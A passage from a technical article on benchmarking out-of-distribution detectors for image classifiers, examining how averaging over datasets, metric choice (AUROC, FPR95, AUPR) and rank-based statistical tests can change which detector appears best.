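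The two means differ by (N − F) / 6, or 2.7 points for MSP. In the ImageNet benchmark, which has two near sets and three far sets, they differ by a tenth of the gap between the group means. Lee and Kang use the plain mean over sets and warn that averaging within groups first would change some of their CIFAR-100 results by more than a point of AUROC. For example, their own untuned score averages 80.7% over the six sets but 79.7% over the two groups.

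A group's standard deviation depends on how the results on its test sets vary together from run to run, so readers can't calculate it from the standard deviations for each set alone. For MSP's near group, the paper reports 3.92, almost exactly the mean of the two sets' standard deviations, 4.86 and 3.00. The results on both sets therefore rose and fell almost in step. If they had varied independently, the figure would have been 2.9. For the far group, the paper reports 1.84, below the 2.1 that independence would give, so lower results on one set partly offset higher results on another.

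These figures also reflect only random variation in training. The four far results have a standard deviation of 8.7 points, so a far mean of "31.72 ± 1.84" can't be used to predict how MSP would do on a fifth far set.

### Results that cancel out within a group

Even a mean over two sets can hide a large difference between them. In the same CIFAR-10 table, outlier exposure has a near mean of 19.84%, almost ten points better than the next best method, LogitNorm, which fixes the length of the logit vector during training. Outlier exposure gets 2.97% on TinyImageNet but 36.71% on CIFAR-100, where six other detectors, including LogitNorm, do better. Its lead comes entirely from TinyImageNet, which resembles the extra images that outlier exposure trains on.

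A more extreme case in the far group is a Mahalanobis detector that combines several layers of the network. Its FPR95 is 1.3% on MNIST and 94.2% on Places365, which is about the same as random guessing. Its mean over the four far datasets is 61.5%, and none of the four results is within 12 points of that.

### Equal sets, equal groups or equal images

The weights can decide which of two detectors looks better. Lee and Kang give AUROCs for GEN and ViM on a vision transformer called ViT-B/16 SWAG:

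| | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | near | near | far | far | far |
| Images | 49,000 | 5,878 | 10,000 | 5,640 | 17,632 |
| GEN | 80.64% | 88.84% | 97.50% | 89.12% | 94.74% |
| ViM | 76.48% | 90.24% | 99.25% | 89.43% | 96.13% |

ViM is ahead on four of the five sets, by between 0.3 and 1.8 points. GEN is ahead only on SSB-hard, but by 4.2 points. Three ways of averaging the same ten numbers give:

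| What counts equally | Weight of the near sets | GEN | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every set | 40% | 90.17% | 90.31% |
| Both groups | 50% | 89.26% | 89.15% |
| Every image | 62% | 86.46% | 84.74% |

ViM does better in the first comparison and GEN in the other two. If the sets within each group count equally, the detectors tie when the near group has a weight of about 45%, between the 40% in the first row and the 50% in the second. A paper that reported only an overall mean could correctly name either detector as better, depending on the weights.

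The margins in the first two rows are tiny, and the two detectors are competing only for third place on this network, behind Lee and Kang's own score and a newer version of the Mahalanobis detector. Lee and Kang tuned GEN and ViM on the test sets to give these competing methods every advantage. This somewhat inflates the AUROCs but doesn't affect the arithmetic of the reversal.

The reversal is also specific to AUROC. At a 5% false-alarm rate, ViM misses fewer OOD images than GEN on average over the five sets (36.2% against 38.7%) and when the groups count equally (39.9% against 42.1%). GEN has a narrow lead only when every image counts equally (50.1% against 50.6%).

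Weighting by images means pooling all the OOD images into one test set. SSB-hard would then supply 56% of the OOD images for ImageNet and 89% of those in the near group, so NINCO would hardly affect the result. This weighting is hard to defend because a dataset's size depends on how its makers collected it, not on how often a detector will encounter such images. SSB-hard is also the most contaminated of the five sets, so GEN's advantage there may come partly from giving high scores to images that shouldn't count as OOD.

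The usual statistical argument for pooling, that larger samples deserve more weight because they are more precise, is weak here. If the images in each set are a random sample and the threshold is fixed, the standard error of GEN's average miss rate is about 0.21 points when the sets are weighted equally and 0.15 points when the images are. Both errors are small compared with the 11-point difference between the two averages.

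Giving each set equal weight also has a weakness, because adding a far set to the benchmark reduces the influence of the near sets. Giving each group equal weight avoids this, but the result then depends on how the sets are grouped. The 2022 version of OpenOOD counted iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near. If those two moved back to the near group, leaving only Textures in the far group, ViM would lead on the mean of group means, 90.0% to 89.8%.

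The right weights depend on the use. For example, an operator who expects mostly unfamiliar species might give iNaturalist and NINCO more weight than Textures. Readers can apply their own weights if a paper reports the result for every pair, as Lee and Kang do for each of their networks.

### Which averages describe a single detector?

An average over OOD sets is easiest to interpret if it equals the result of one test on a mixture of those sets. Only some metrics have this property.

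Suppose the tester uses the same network and the same ID images for every pair, and mixes the OOD sets so that a share w_k of the mixture comes from set k. The shares sum to one. A random image from the mixture comes from set k with probability w_k, and then it scores higher than a random ID image with a probability equal to that set's AUROC (ties again counting half). So:

AUROC on the mixture = w_1 × AUROC_1 + w_2 × AUROC_2 + …

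The miss rate at 5% false alarms, which is the ID-positive FPR95, works the same way. Its threshold depends only on the ID images, so it is the same for every set. If M_k is the share of set k below that threshold, then:

miss rate on the mixture = w_1 × M_1 + w_2 × M_2 + …

These formulas give the result on the pooled data if the weights are image counts, and on a mixture with equally many images from each set if the weights are equal. The unweighted means in papers therefore describe how a detector would perform in use if its OOD inputs came equally often from each test set. A mean of group means describes its performance when half of the OOD inputs are near-OOD and half are far-OOD.

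The OOD-positive FPR95, the false alarm rate at 95% detection, doesn't follow this pattern because each OOD set has its own threshold. An example shows the size of the effect. The scores in each set are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for the ID set, 4 for an easy OOD set, and 1 for a hard OOD set of the same size as the easy one.

| Metric | Easy set | Hard set | Mean of the two | Both sets mixed |
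|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 99.8% | 76.0% | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| Miss rate at 5% false alarms | 0.9% | 74.1% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| False alarm rate at 95% detection | 0.9% | 74.1% | 37.5% | 61.1% |
| Smallest detection error | 2.3% | 30.9% | 16.6% | 20.3% |

Because all the scores are equally spread, the two versions of FPR95 are equal on each set, and both average 37.5%. However, only the miss rate is still 37.5% on the mixture.

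The results differ because they use different thresholds. The detector catches 95% of the easy set at a threshold of 2.36, which hardly any ID image exceeds, but to catch 95% of the hard set it needs a threshold of −0.64, which 74% of ID images exceed. With a single threshold of −0.28, it catches nearly all of the easy set and 90% of the hard set, or 95% of the mixture, but 61% of ID images exceed that threshold. If an operator accepted false alarms on only 37.5% of ID images, the detector would catch less than 88% of the mixture.

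The mean can also be too high. Suppose a detector is perfect, but 8% of the images in one of two equally large OOD sets really belong to the ID classes. By the contamination formula from the previous section, the false alarm rate at 95% detection is 37.5% for that set and 0% for the clean one, so the mean is 18.8%. In the mixture, only 4% of the images belong to the ID classes. The detector can miss all of them and still detect 95% of the mixture, so the false alarm rate there is 0%.

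The last row of the table uses DeVries and Taylor's detection error, which is the smallest average of the two error rates over all thresholds. The mean of this error over the test sets can be lower than the smallest error on an equal mixture of them, but never higher, because a threshold chosen separately for each set is always at least as good for that set as a shared one. The ODIN paper's definition of detection error doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the ID-positive FPR95.

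### AUPR and the number of images

AUPR fails for a different reason, since precision, the share of accepted images that are ID, depends on how many images of each kind are in the test. Suppose a detector accepts 9,500 of 10,000 ID images, along with 1,000 of the 10,000 images in one OOD set and 5,000 of the 10,000 in another. Precision is 90.5% in the first pair and 65.5% in the second, with a mean of 78.0%. With both OOD sets in the same test, precision is 9,500 out of 15,500, or 61.3%. Part of the drop comes from having twice as many OOD images, but precision is still only 76.0% if the tester uses half of each OOD set to keep the OOD total at 10,000.

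AUPR combines such precisions over all thresholds, so a mean AUPR isn't in general the AUPR of the mixture either. In the ImageNet near group, random guessing has an AUPR-Out of 52% on SSB-hard and 12% on NINCO, so its near mean is 32%, but it gets 55% on the two sets pooled. A result of 45% would therefore be better than chance as a near mean but worse than chance as a pooled result, and most readers couldn't tell this from the numbers alone.

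### One threshold for every OOD set

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues want testers to keep one threshold for every OOD set, and they did so in their ODIN example. The mean of the example's three miss rates, 22.2%, is therefore the miss rate of a single threshold that an operator could use.

All six pairs use the same CIFAR-10 images as ID data, so MSP's false alarm rates range from 23.64% to 53.08% only because the thresholds differ. The far-OOD mean of 31.72% averages the rates at four thresholds in each training run, but an operator can choose only one threshold. A threshold that catches 95% of Places365 would catch more than 95% of MNIST, with more false alarms than the threshold set for MNIST.

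The same figures can be used to estimate the false alarm rate if one threshold had to catch at least 95% of every set. In each run, the operator would need the lowest of the six thresholds, which has the highest of the six false alarm rates. For MSP, this rate averages at least 53%, compared with the six-set mean of 37%.

This stricter requirement can change how detectors rank. Outlier exposure has a lower mean FPR95 over the six sets than LogitNorm (15.4% versus 19.0%). But on CIFAR-100, the hardest set for both, outlier exposure has an FPR95 of 36.7% and LogitNorm has 34.4%. LogitNorm would therefore probably give fewer false alarms if the detector had to catch 95% of every set. The 2.3-point difference on CIFAR-100 is about the size of the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that LogitNorm is better, but outlier exposure no longer leads.

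If an operator knew that all OOD inputs would be of one particular kind, and had enough examples to set the threshold for it, the mean of OOD-positive FPR95s would estimate the false alarm rate for a kind chosen at random from the test sets. Few operators are in that position, and one who expects a mixture would learn more from the false alarm rate on the mixture, which a tester can calculate from the scores already used for the separate pairs.

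The weights also matter when OOD images are used to build a detector. When Lee and Kang held out a whole dataset, they pooled the remaining OOD datasets for fitting, so larger datasets had more influence. SSB-hard supplies 56% of the OOD images for ImageNet, and SVHN supplies 36% of those for CIFAR-100. They repeated the experiments giving every dataset equal influence and found that the weighting didn't explain the inflation. For a linear fit on the unsorted class distances, the inflation changed from 8.3 to 7.8 points on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 18.3 points on CIFAR-100.

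### Averages over ID datasets

Denipitiyage and colleagues also average across ID datasets. For each detector, they average the near-OOD means for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. MSP's near-OOD FPR95s are 48.17%, 54.80% and 54.82%, which average 52.60%.

An average over dataset pairs describes a method for building detectors, and even for AUROC it no longer describes one detector on one mixture of images. Each ID dataset has its own network, and the scores of different networks aren't on a common scale. A tester couldn't pool the images either, because a CIFAR-100 photograph is OOD for the first network and ID for the second. The average AUROC is the probability that one of the three networks, picked at random, correctly orders an ID image and an OOD image. The average miss rate at 5% false alarms describes three systems used side by side, each with a threshold set on its own ID data.

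The three ID datasets are also not independent tests. Two of them are CIFAR datasets, which share all four far sets and one near set, and each is the other's second near set. A detector's 11 far results come from only six OOD datasets, and Textures appears three times. The average therefore favors methods that suit small images. Outlier exposure beats RankOOD by 10.5 points in the near average (34.3% against 44.8%), although RankOOD is 2.3 points better on ImageNet-200.

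A simpler problem is that missing results can leave detectors with averages over different datasets. CSI, which trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image, has no results on ImageNet-200 because Zhang and colleagues found that running it there took too much computation. Its near average of 51.96% therefore covers only the two CIFAR datasets. MSP does slightly better on those two, averaging 51.49%, but its full near average is 52.60% because it includes ImageNet-200, which makes CSI look better. A table should either leave such an average blank or compare all the detectors on the datasets they share.

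Lee and Kang (2026) keep ImageNet and CIFAR-100 separate and average over networks instead. Each ImageNet result is a mean over five OOD sets and then over 11 networks. For CIFAR-100, they first average three training runs of each of six network designs, so that extra runs of the same design don't count as extra evidence. Over all 11 ImageNet networks, GEN scores higher than ViM whether the sets are weighted equally (86.0% to 85.5%) or the groups are (85.0% to 84.0%), so the reversal on the vision transformer disappears. The mean can still be far from the result a user gets on a single network. For example, the energy score averages 75.8% but ranges from 52.5% to 90.4% across networks.

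Other papers summarize their results as a single improvement. The abstract of *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also from 2026, reports that its detector improves the average AUROC by 1.63% and reduces FPR95 by 2.30%. The abstract doesn't name the datasets in the average or the baseline detector, and "2.30%" could mean percentage points or a relative reduction.

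That ambiguity can double the apparent size of a gain. The abstract of *RankOOD* reports a 4.3% reduction in FPR95 on one near-OOD benchmark. The tables show a fall from 52.30% to 50.05%, which is 2.25 percentage points, or 4.3% of the earlier value. The paper also uses relative changes when it compares its method with the best earlier detector based on class rankings. There, the text gives the fall in the far-OOD average as 7.5%, which is 2.6 percentage points in the table.

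## Can an average show which detector is best?

An average is a good guide for choosing a detector only if the detectors rank in roughly the same order on each dataset pair. Tajwar and colleagues checked this in 2021 with four detectors and 16 dataset pairs. Their ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and they drew the OOD sets from a list of seven. For each ID dataset, all four detectors used the same trained network, so differences in training couldn't favour any of them. The detectors were MSP, ODIN, Mahalanobis and their own method, POD. For each class, POD averages the squared distances in feature space from the test image to 20 training images, and it uses the smallest average as the score.

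No detector beat another on all 16 pairs. The table shows the number of pairs on which the detector in each row had a higher AUROC than the detector in each column. The number before the arrow is for networks trained on the full ID dataset, and the number after the arrow is for networks trained on a tenth of that dataset.

| | against MSP | against ODIN | against Mahalanobis | against POD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
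| MSP | – | 2 → 3 | 2 → 9 | 3 → 3 |
| ODIN | 14 → 13 | – | 4 → 13 | 4 → 13 |
| Mahalanobis | 14 → 7 | 12 → 3 | – | 12 → 6 |
| POD | 13 → 13 | 12 → 3 | 4 → 10 | – |

With full training data, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs, but with a tenth of the data it won on only 3. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the drop to the covariance matrix, which describes the shape of the Gaussians that the Mahalanobis detector fits to the features. For 512 features, this matrix has more than 131,000 distinct entries, which must be estimated from only 5,000 images in the reduced CIFAR-10. POD uses the same features but doesn't need the matrix. It lost to Mahalanobis on most pairs with full data and beat it on most with the reduced data, which supports their explanation.

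The reversal remained when Tajwar and colleagues tuned ODIN and Mahalanobis separately for each pair, using that pair's OOD images. Mahalanobis won on 11 of the 16 pairs with the full data and on 6 with a tenth of it.

### Why the order can reverse

Tajwar and colleagues also built two toy datasets of points on a plane to show how the order can depend on the data. They compared MSP, using a linear classifier with two classes, with a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training point. For such a classifier, the top probability is

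p = 1 / (1 + exp(−|w·x + b|))

where w·x + b is zero on the boundary between the classes and grows in size with distance from it. MSP therefore depends only on how far a point is from the boundary.

In the first dataset, the OOD points are far from both the boundary and the training points. The classifier is more confident about them than about any ID point, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance detector has 100%. In the second dataset, the OOD points are close to the boundary, most ID points are spread out, and a few stray ID points are next to the OOD ones. MSP has an AUROC of 100% there, and the distance detector has 32.5%. Both methods classify every ID test point correctly in both datasets, so classification accuracy does not reveal either failure.

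More training runs or better tuning wouldn't fix this, because each score leaves out the quantity that the other uses. An average over many datasets therefore depends partly on how many of them resemble each toy example. The examples don't rule out a detector that does well on both, and ViM, for one, combines features with logits. The toy examples are extreme, but the 16 pairs show that the detectors' order changes on real images too.

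### Changes of rank in OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern in a much larger comparison, OpenOOD v1.5, where no method is best on every benchmark. The table shows near-OOD AUROCs for six detectors that work on an already trained network, including RMDS, a modified Mahalanobis detector. The last column is the mean of the other four.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K | Mean |
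|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 88.09% | 80.90% | **83.69%** | 77.14% | 82.46% |
| RMDS | 89.80% | 80.15% | 82.57% | 76.99% | 82.38% |
| Max-Logit | 87.52% | **81.05%** | 82.90% | 76.46% | 81.98% |
| MSP | 88.03% | 80.27% | 83.34% | 76.02% | 81.92% |
| KNN | **90.64%** | 80.18% | 81.57% | 71.10% | 80.87% |
| ASH | 75.27% | 78.20% | 82.38% | **78.17%** | 78.51% |

Bold numbers are the best among all detectors of this type, not only these six. A different detector leads on each ID dataset. ASH leads on ImageNet-1K but is almost 13 points behind MSP on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling leads on only one dataset but has the best mean, less than a tenth of a point ahead of RMDS.

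The ranking of detectors also depends on the network. On ImageNet-1K, ASH and ReAct are the two best detectors with a ResNet-50, but both do much worse with vision transformers, which suit RMDS better. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tests 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s that differ only in their training, using eight OOD sets. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's summary of the results, no detector was best for every training recipe.

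Zhang and colleagues think there is no clear winner partly because earlier work evaluated detectors inconsistently. This may have led researchers to design their detectors for different datasets. But OpenOOD tests all the detectors in the same way, and their ranking still changes.

### Does the leader on average lead on the next dataset?

The OpenOOD results allow a rough check of whether an average predicts the best detector on a new ID dataset. Leave out one of the four datasets, find the detector with the best near-OOD mean on the other three, and see how it does on the one left out. This table covers the 19 detectors of this type with results on all four datasets:

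| Dataset left out | Best mean on the other three | Its place on the dataset left out | Points behind the best there |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 4th | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | RMDS | 7th | 0.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | RMDS | 4th | 1.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | Temperature scaling | 3rd | 1.0 |

The chosen detector is never the best on the remaining dataset, and on average it is 1.4 points behind the best one. Always using MSP is hardly worse, at 1.5 points behind. On the far-OOD sets, choosing by the average is slightly worse than always using MSP (6.1 points behind against 5.5). This is mainly because ASH has the best far-OOD mean on the other three datasets but is 15 points behind ViM on CIFAR-10.

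Four datasets are too few for a precise estimate, and the two ImageNet benchmarks share their OOD sets. Still, the near-OOD results suggest that a good average is more reliable for finding a reasonable detector than for finding the best one.

### What the number after "±" measures

Papers often report a standard deviation with an average. Wan and colleagues give an FPR95 of 48.17 ± 3.92% and an AUROC of 88.03 ± 0.25% for MSP on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, with standard deviations taken over three training runs. FPR95 varies much more between runs because it depends on the scores around one threshold, whereas AUROC combines all thresholds.

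With only three runs, even the mean over runs is uncertain. If results are normally distributed across runs, the 95% margin of error is 9.7 points for FPR95 (4.30 × 3.92 / √3) and 0.6 points for AUROC. A comparison between two detectors can be more precise when both are tested on the same networks, because some of the variation affects both equally. To show this, a paper has to report the difference between the detectors in each run.

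However, the standard deviation over runs doesn't reflect differences between OOD sets. Suppose a tester averages over T randomly chosen datasets and n training runs. If V_data is the variance between datasets and V_run is the variance of the average between runs, then approximately:

variance of the average = V_data / T + V_run / n

Training more networks reduces only the second term. MSP's six FPR95 values for CIFAR-10, listed in the previous section, have a standard deviation of 11.3 points, so the first term alone gives their mean a standard error of 4.6 points. This figure assumes that the six sets are a random sample of possible OOD datasets, but researchers picked them because they were available and had suitable classes.

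Results on a new dataset can fall far outside the range of results on the old ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the strongest network on the existing OOD sets has a mean FPR95 of 21.2% on them and 65.0% on the new set. Both figures use the best of 21 detectors for each dataset, so a poor choice of detector can't explain the gap. No number of training runs on the old sets would have predicted this result, although the new set is an unusually hard test because its images come from ImageNet's own validation set.

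Statistical tests over training runs have the same limitation. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, trained networks in four ways, each with its own OOD score, and ran each combination five times. One was triplet loss, which teaches a network to place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. On the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, triplet loss had the best AUROC, 88.85%, compared with 88.23% for ordinary training. Welch's t-test, which they used to compare methods, gives a p-value of about 0.03 for this difference, so it is probably not due only to random variation between training runs. On ImageNet-200, triplet loss came last, nine points behind ordinary training.

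### Wins, ranks and worst cases

Researchers have several alternatives to averaging the results themselves. In this invented example, three detectors have the following AUROCs on five OOD sets:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 | Mean | First places | Mean rank | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 89% | 88% | 91% | 70% | **85.6%** | 0 | 2.0 | 70% |
| B | 91% | 90% | 89% | 92% | 55% | 83.4% | **4** | **1.4** | 55% |
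| C | 80% | 79% | 82% | 81% | 78% | 80.0% | 1 | 2.6 | **78%** |

A has the best mean, B has the most first places and the best mean rank, and C has the best worst-case result. Win counts and ranks ignore the size of a difference, so B's four one-point leads over A outweigh its 15-point deficit on set 5. Ignoring size is useful if one very easy or very hard dataset would otherwise dominate the mean, but harmful if the large deficit is a failure that matters.

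Ranks also depend on which other detectors are in the table. Suppose someone adds four weak detectors that score 60% on every set. All four beat B on set 5, so B's mean rank worsens from 1.4 to 2.2, while A's stays at 2.0. A now ranks above B, although neither detector's results have changed. Adding detectors doesn't affect the mean scores of those already in the table.

The worst result ignores every test set except one, so it can rank detectors differently from the mean. Wan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results include their own detector, AOE, and an older one, DOE, both of which train on extra outlier images. AOE has FPR95s of 33.6% on CIFAR-100 and 1.3% on TinyImageNet, while DOE has 28.3% and 12.5%. AOE therefore has the better near-OOD mean (17.4% against 20.4%) but the worse result on CIFAR-100, the harder near set for both. When the far sets are included, AOE has the better worst result,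 because DOE's FPR95 on MNIST is 35.7%. But that is only two points above AOE's worst result, and DOE's standard deviation over runs on MNIST is 3.3 points, so the runs don't clearly show which detector has the better worst case.

When datasets differ in difficulty, a detector's worst result may simply come from the hardest dataset. Measuring how far each detector is behind the best one on the same dataset avoids this problem. In the OpenOOD table, RMDS is never more than 1.2 points behind the best detector, while temperature scaling is up to 2.6 points behind. By this measure, RMDS is the safer of the two, although its mean is slightly lower.

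### Testing whether a difference in ranks could be chance

The Friedman test checks whether detectors' mean ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If k detectors have mean ranks r_1 to r_k over N dataset pairs, the test statistic is:

Q = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × (r_1² + … + r_k² − k(k + 1)² / 4)

Q is zero if all the mean ranks are equal. In the example with five sets, Q is 3.6. If the three detectors were equally good, a value at least this high would occur about 18% of the time, so five sets are too few to establish B's lead.

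The win counts from Tajwar and colleagues are enough to apply the test to their 16 pairs, because a detector's rank on a pair is one plus the number of detectors that beat it there:

| Training data | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | POD | Q | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.56 | 2.63 | 1.63 | 2.19 | 19.3 | 0.0002 |
| A tenth | 3.06 | 1.56 | 3.00 | 2.38 | 14.0 | 0.003 |

If the pairs are treated as independent, the differences are significant in both cases, but Mahalanobis is the best detector in one and ODIN in the other. A significant result therefore doesn't mean the same ranking will hold under other conditions.

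The Friedman test doesn't identify which detectors differ. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use Conover's procedure for this, which treats two detectors as different if the gap between their mean ranks is larger than:

t × √(2 × (k(k + 1)(2k + 1) / 6 − r_1² − … − r_k²) / ((N − 1)(k − 1)))

The value t is the cut-off from Student's t distribution, about 2.01 for the 16 pairs. With full training data, the gap must exceed 0.73 to be significant, so Mahalanobis and POD are statistically tied, as are POD and ODIN, but Mahalanobis and ODIN are not. Because two detectors tied with a third may not be tied with each other, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier look for groups in which every detector is tied with every other. With full training data, the top group contains Mahalanobis and POD. With a tenth of the data, it contains only ODIN, by a narrow margin over POD.

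Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors in pairs with another test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the differences between two detectors across scenarios by size, then adds up the ranks favouring each detector and compares the two totals. This keeps more information than a win count, but not the actual sizes of the differences. In the five-set example, B's deficit of 15 points on set 5 would count the same if it were only two points, since it would still be the largest difference.

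### When the tests count the same evidence twice

These tests treat each dataset pair or scenario as separate evidence. Counting each of the five sets in the example ten times would add no information about which detector is better and would leave the mean ranks unchanged, but Q would rise from 3.6 to 36, and the p-value would fall from 18% to less than one in ten million.

Test cases in real benchmarks can partly duplicate each other. Tajwar and colleagues test 16 dataset pairs, but these involve only three ID datasets, so five or six pairs share each trained network at a given amount of training data. If a network happens to suit one detector, that detector can gain several wins at once. Guérin and colleagues use 54 scenarios but only six networks, two for each of three ID datasets. In 36 of the scenarios, the OOD images are copies of the ID test images altered by changes such as blur or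 small distortions designed to fool the classifier. The 54 scenarios therefore probably provide much less independent evidence than 54 separate experiments would.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also rank the detectors separately by AURC and AUGRC, though both metrics are computed from the same scores and labels. They acknowledge that their method requires a result for every detector in every comparison. It also assumes exchangeability, which means that if the detectors were equally good, every order would be equally likely in each comparison. Researchers can reduce the problem of shared data by averaging closely related results first, or by resampling whole ID datasets and networks instead of individual pairs. But with only three ID datasets, either approach would leave a lot of uncertainty.

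### Which detectors tie for first place?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 detectors on four ID datasets, using the near, mid and far groups that they derived from CLIP distances. The top groups vary with the ID dataset and the training method, so this table lists the detectors that appear in them most often, or across the different ID datasets:

| Network | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
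|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, a convolutional network | Energy, Max-Logit, NNGuide | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide |
| Vision transformer | PCA reconstruction error, ViM, pNML, NNGuide, Max-Logit, Mahalanobis++ | pNML, Residual, ViM |

On VGG-13, detectors based on logits do well on near sets, while detectors that use the position of an image's features, such as CTM and fDBD, do better on far sets. CTM measures the angle between the features and the weights of the closest class, and fDBD measures the distance to the boundaries between classes. On the vision transformer, however, no one type of detector leads on the near sets. Residual is among the leaders on the far sets, and it uses only the part of the features from which ViM builds its virtual class.

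Detectors can tie for first because results are noisy, even if they aren't equally good. The top groups average 4.1 detectors with FPR95 and 2.5 with AUGRC. The detector that wins on AUGRC is also in the top group on FPR95 in 83% of cases, so FPR95 mostly fails to separate detectors that AUGRC can separate.

With 22 detectors, there are 231 pairs to compare, so testing each pair at the 5% level would find about 12 false differences on average if all the detectors were equal. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier don't correct for this in their main results. When they did apply a correction, every top group kept all its members, and some groups could gain members. So the evidence that a listed detector belongs in the top group is stronger than the evidence that an unlisted one doesn't.

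They also tried to predict a shortlist of good detectors for a new network from the geometry of its features, without any OOD images. They trained the predictor on VGG-13 networks and tested it on ResNet-18 networks. The gap to the best of all 22 detectors was 55% smaller on near sets and 80% smaller on far sets for the best detector on the shortlist than for the strongest single detector. But this comparison uses only the best of about eight detectors on each shortlist, and an operator would still have to choose among them. Random shortlists of the same size also reduced the gap, by about 30% and 44%. On ImageNet networks, the predictor did about as well as a random shortlist.

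### The case for averages

The main argument for averages is that a fixed set of tests makes papers comparable. If every paper chose its own datasets, training methods and way of summarizing results, readers couldn't tell whether a better result came from the detector or the test. Using OpenOOD, Wan and colleagues could compare AOE in 2026 with the near-OOD AUROC of 88.03% that Zhang and colleagues had published for MSP in 2024. Mean ranks can be compared this way only if both papers include the same detectors.

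Averages can also identify detectors that do badly almost everywhere. The multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis detector has near-OOD AUROCs between 46% and 60% on all four ID datasets in OpenOOD, so no reasonable weighting would make it competitive with MSP, which gets 76% to 88%.

Zhang and colleagues add that near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC rise roughly together on ImageNet-1K, so an improvement on one group is likely to help on the other, which would make the choice of weights less important. But the pattern depends heavily on weak detectors. Across the 19 detectors that work on an already trained network, the rank correlation between near and far AUROC is 0.42. Among the 15 with a near AUROC above 70%, it is −0.17, so near AUROC is a poor predictor of far AUROC for these detectors. MSP, for instance, is four points ahead of ViM on the near sets and more than seven points behind it on the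 far sets.
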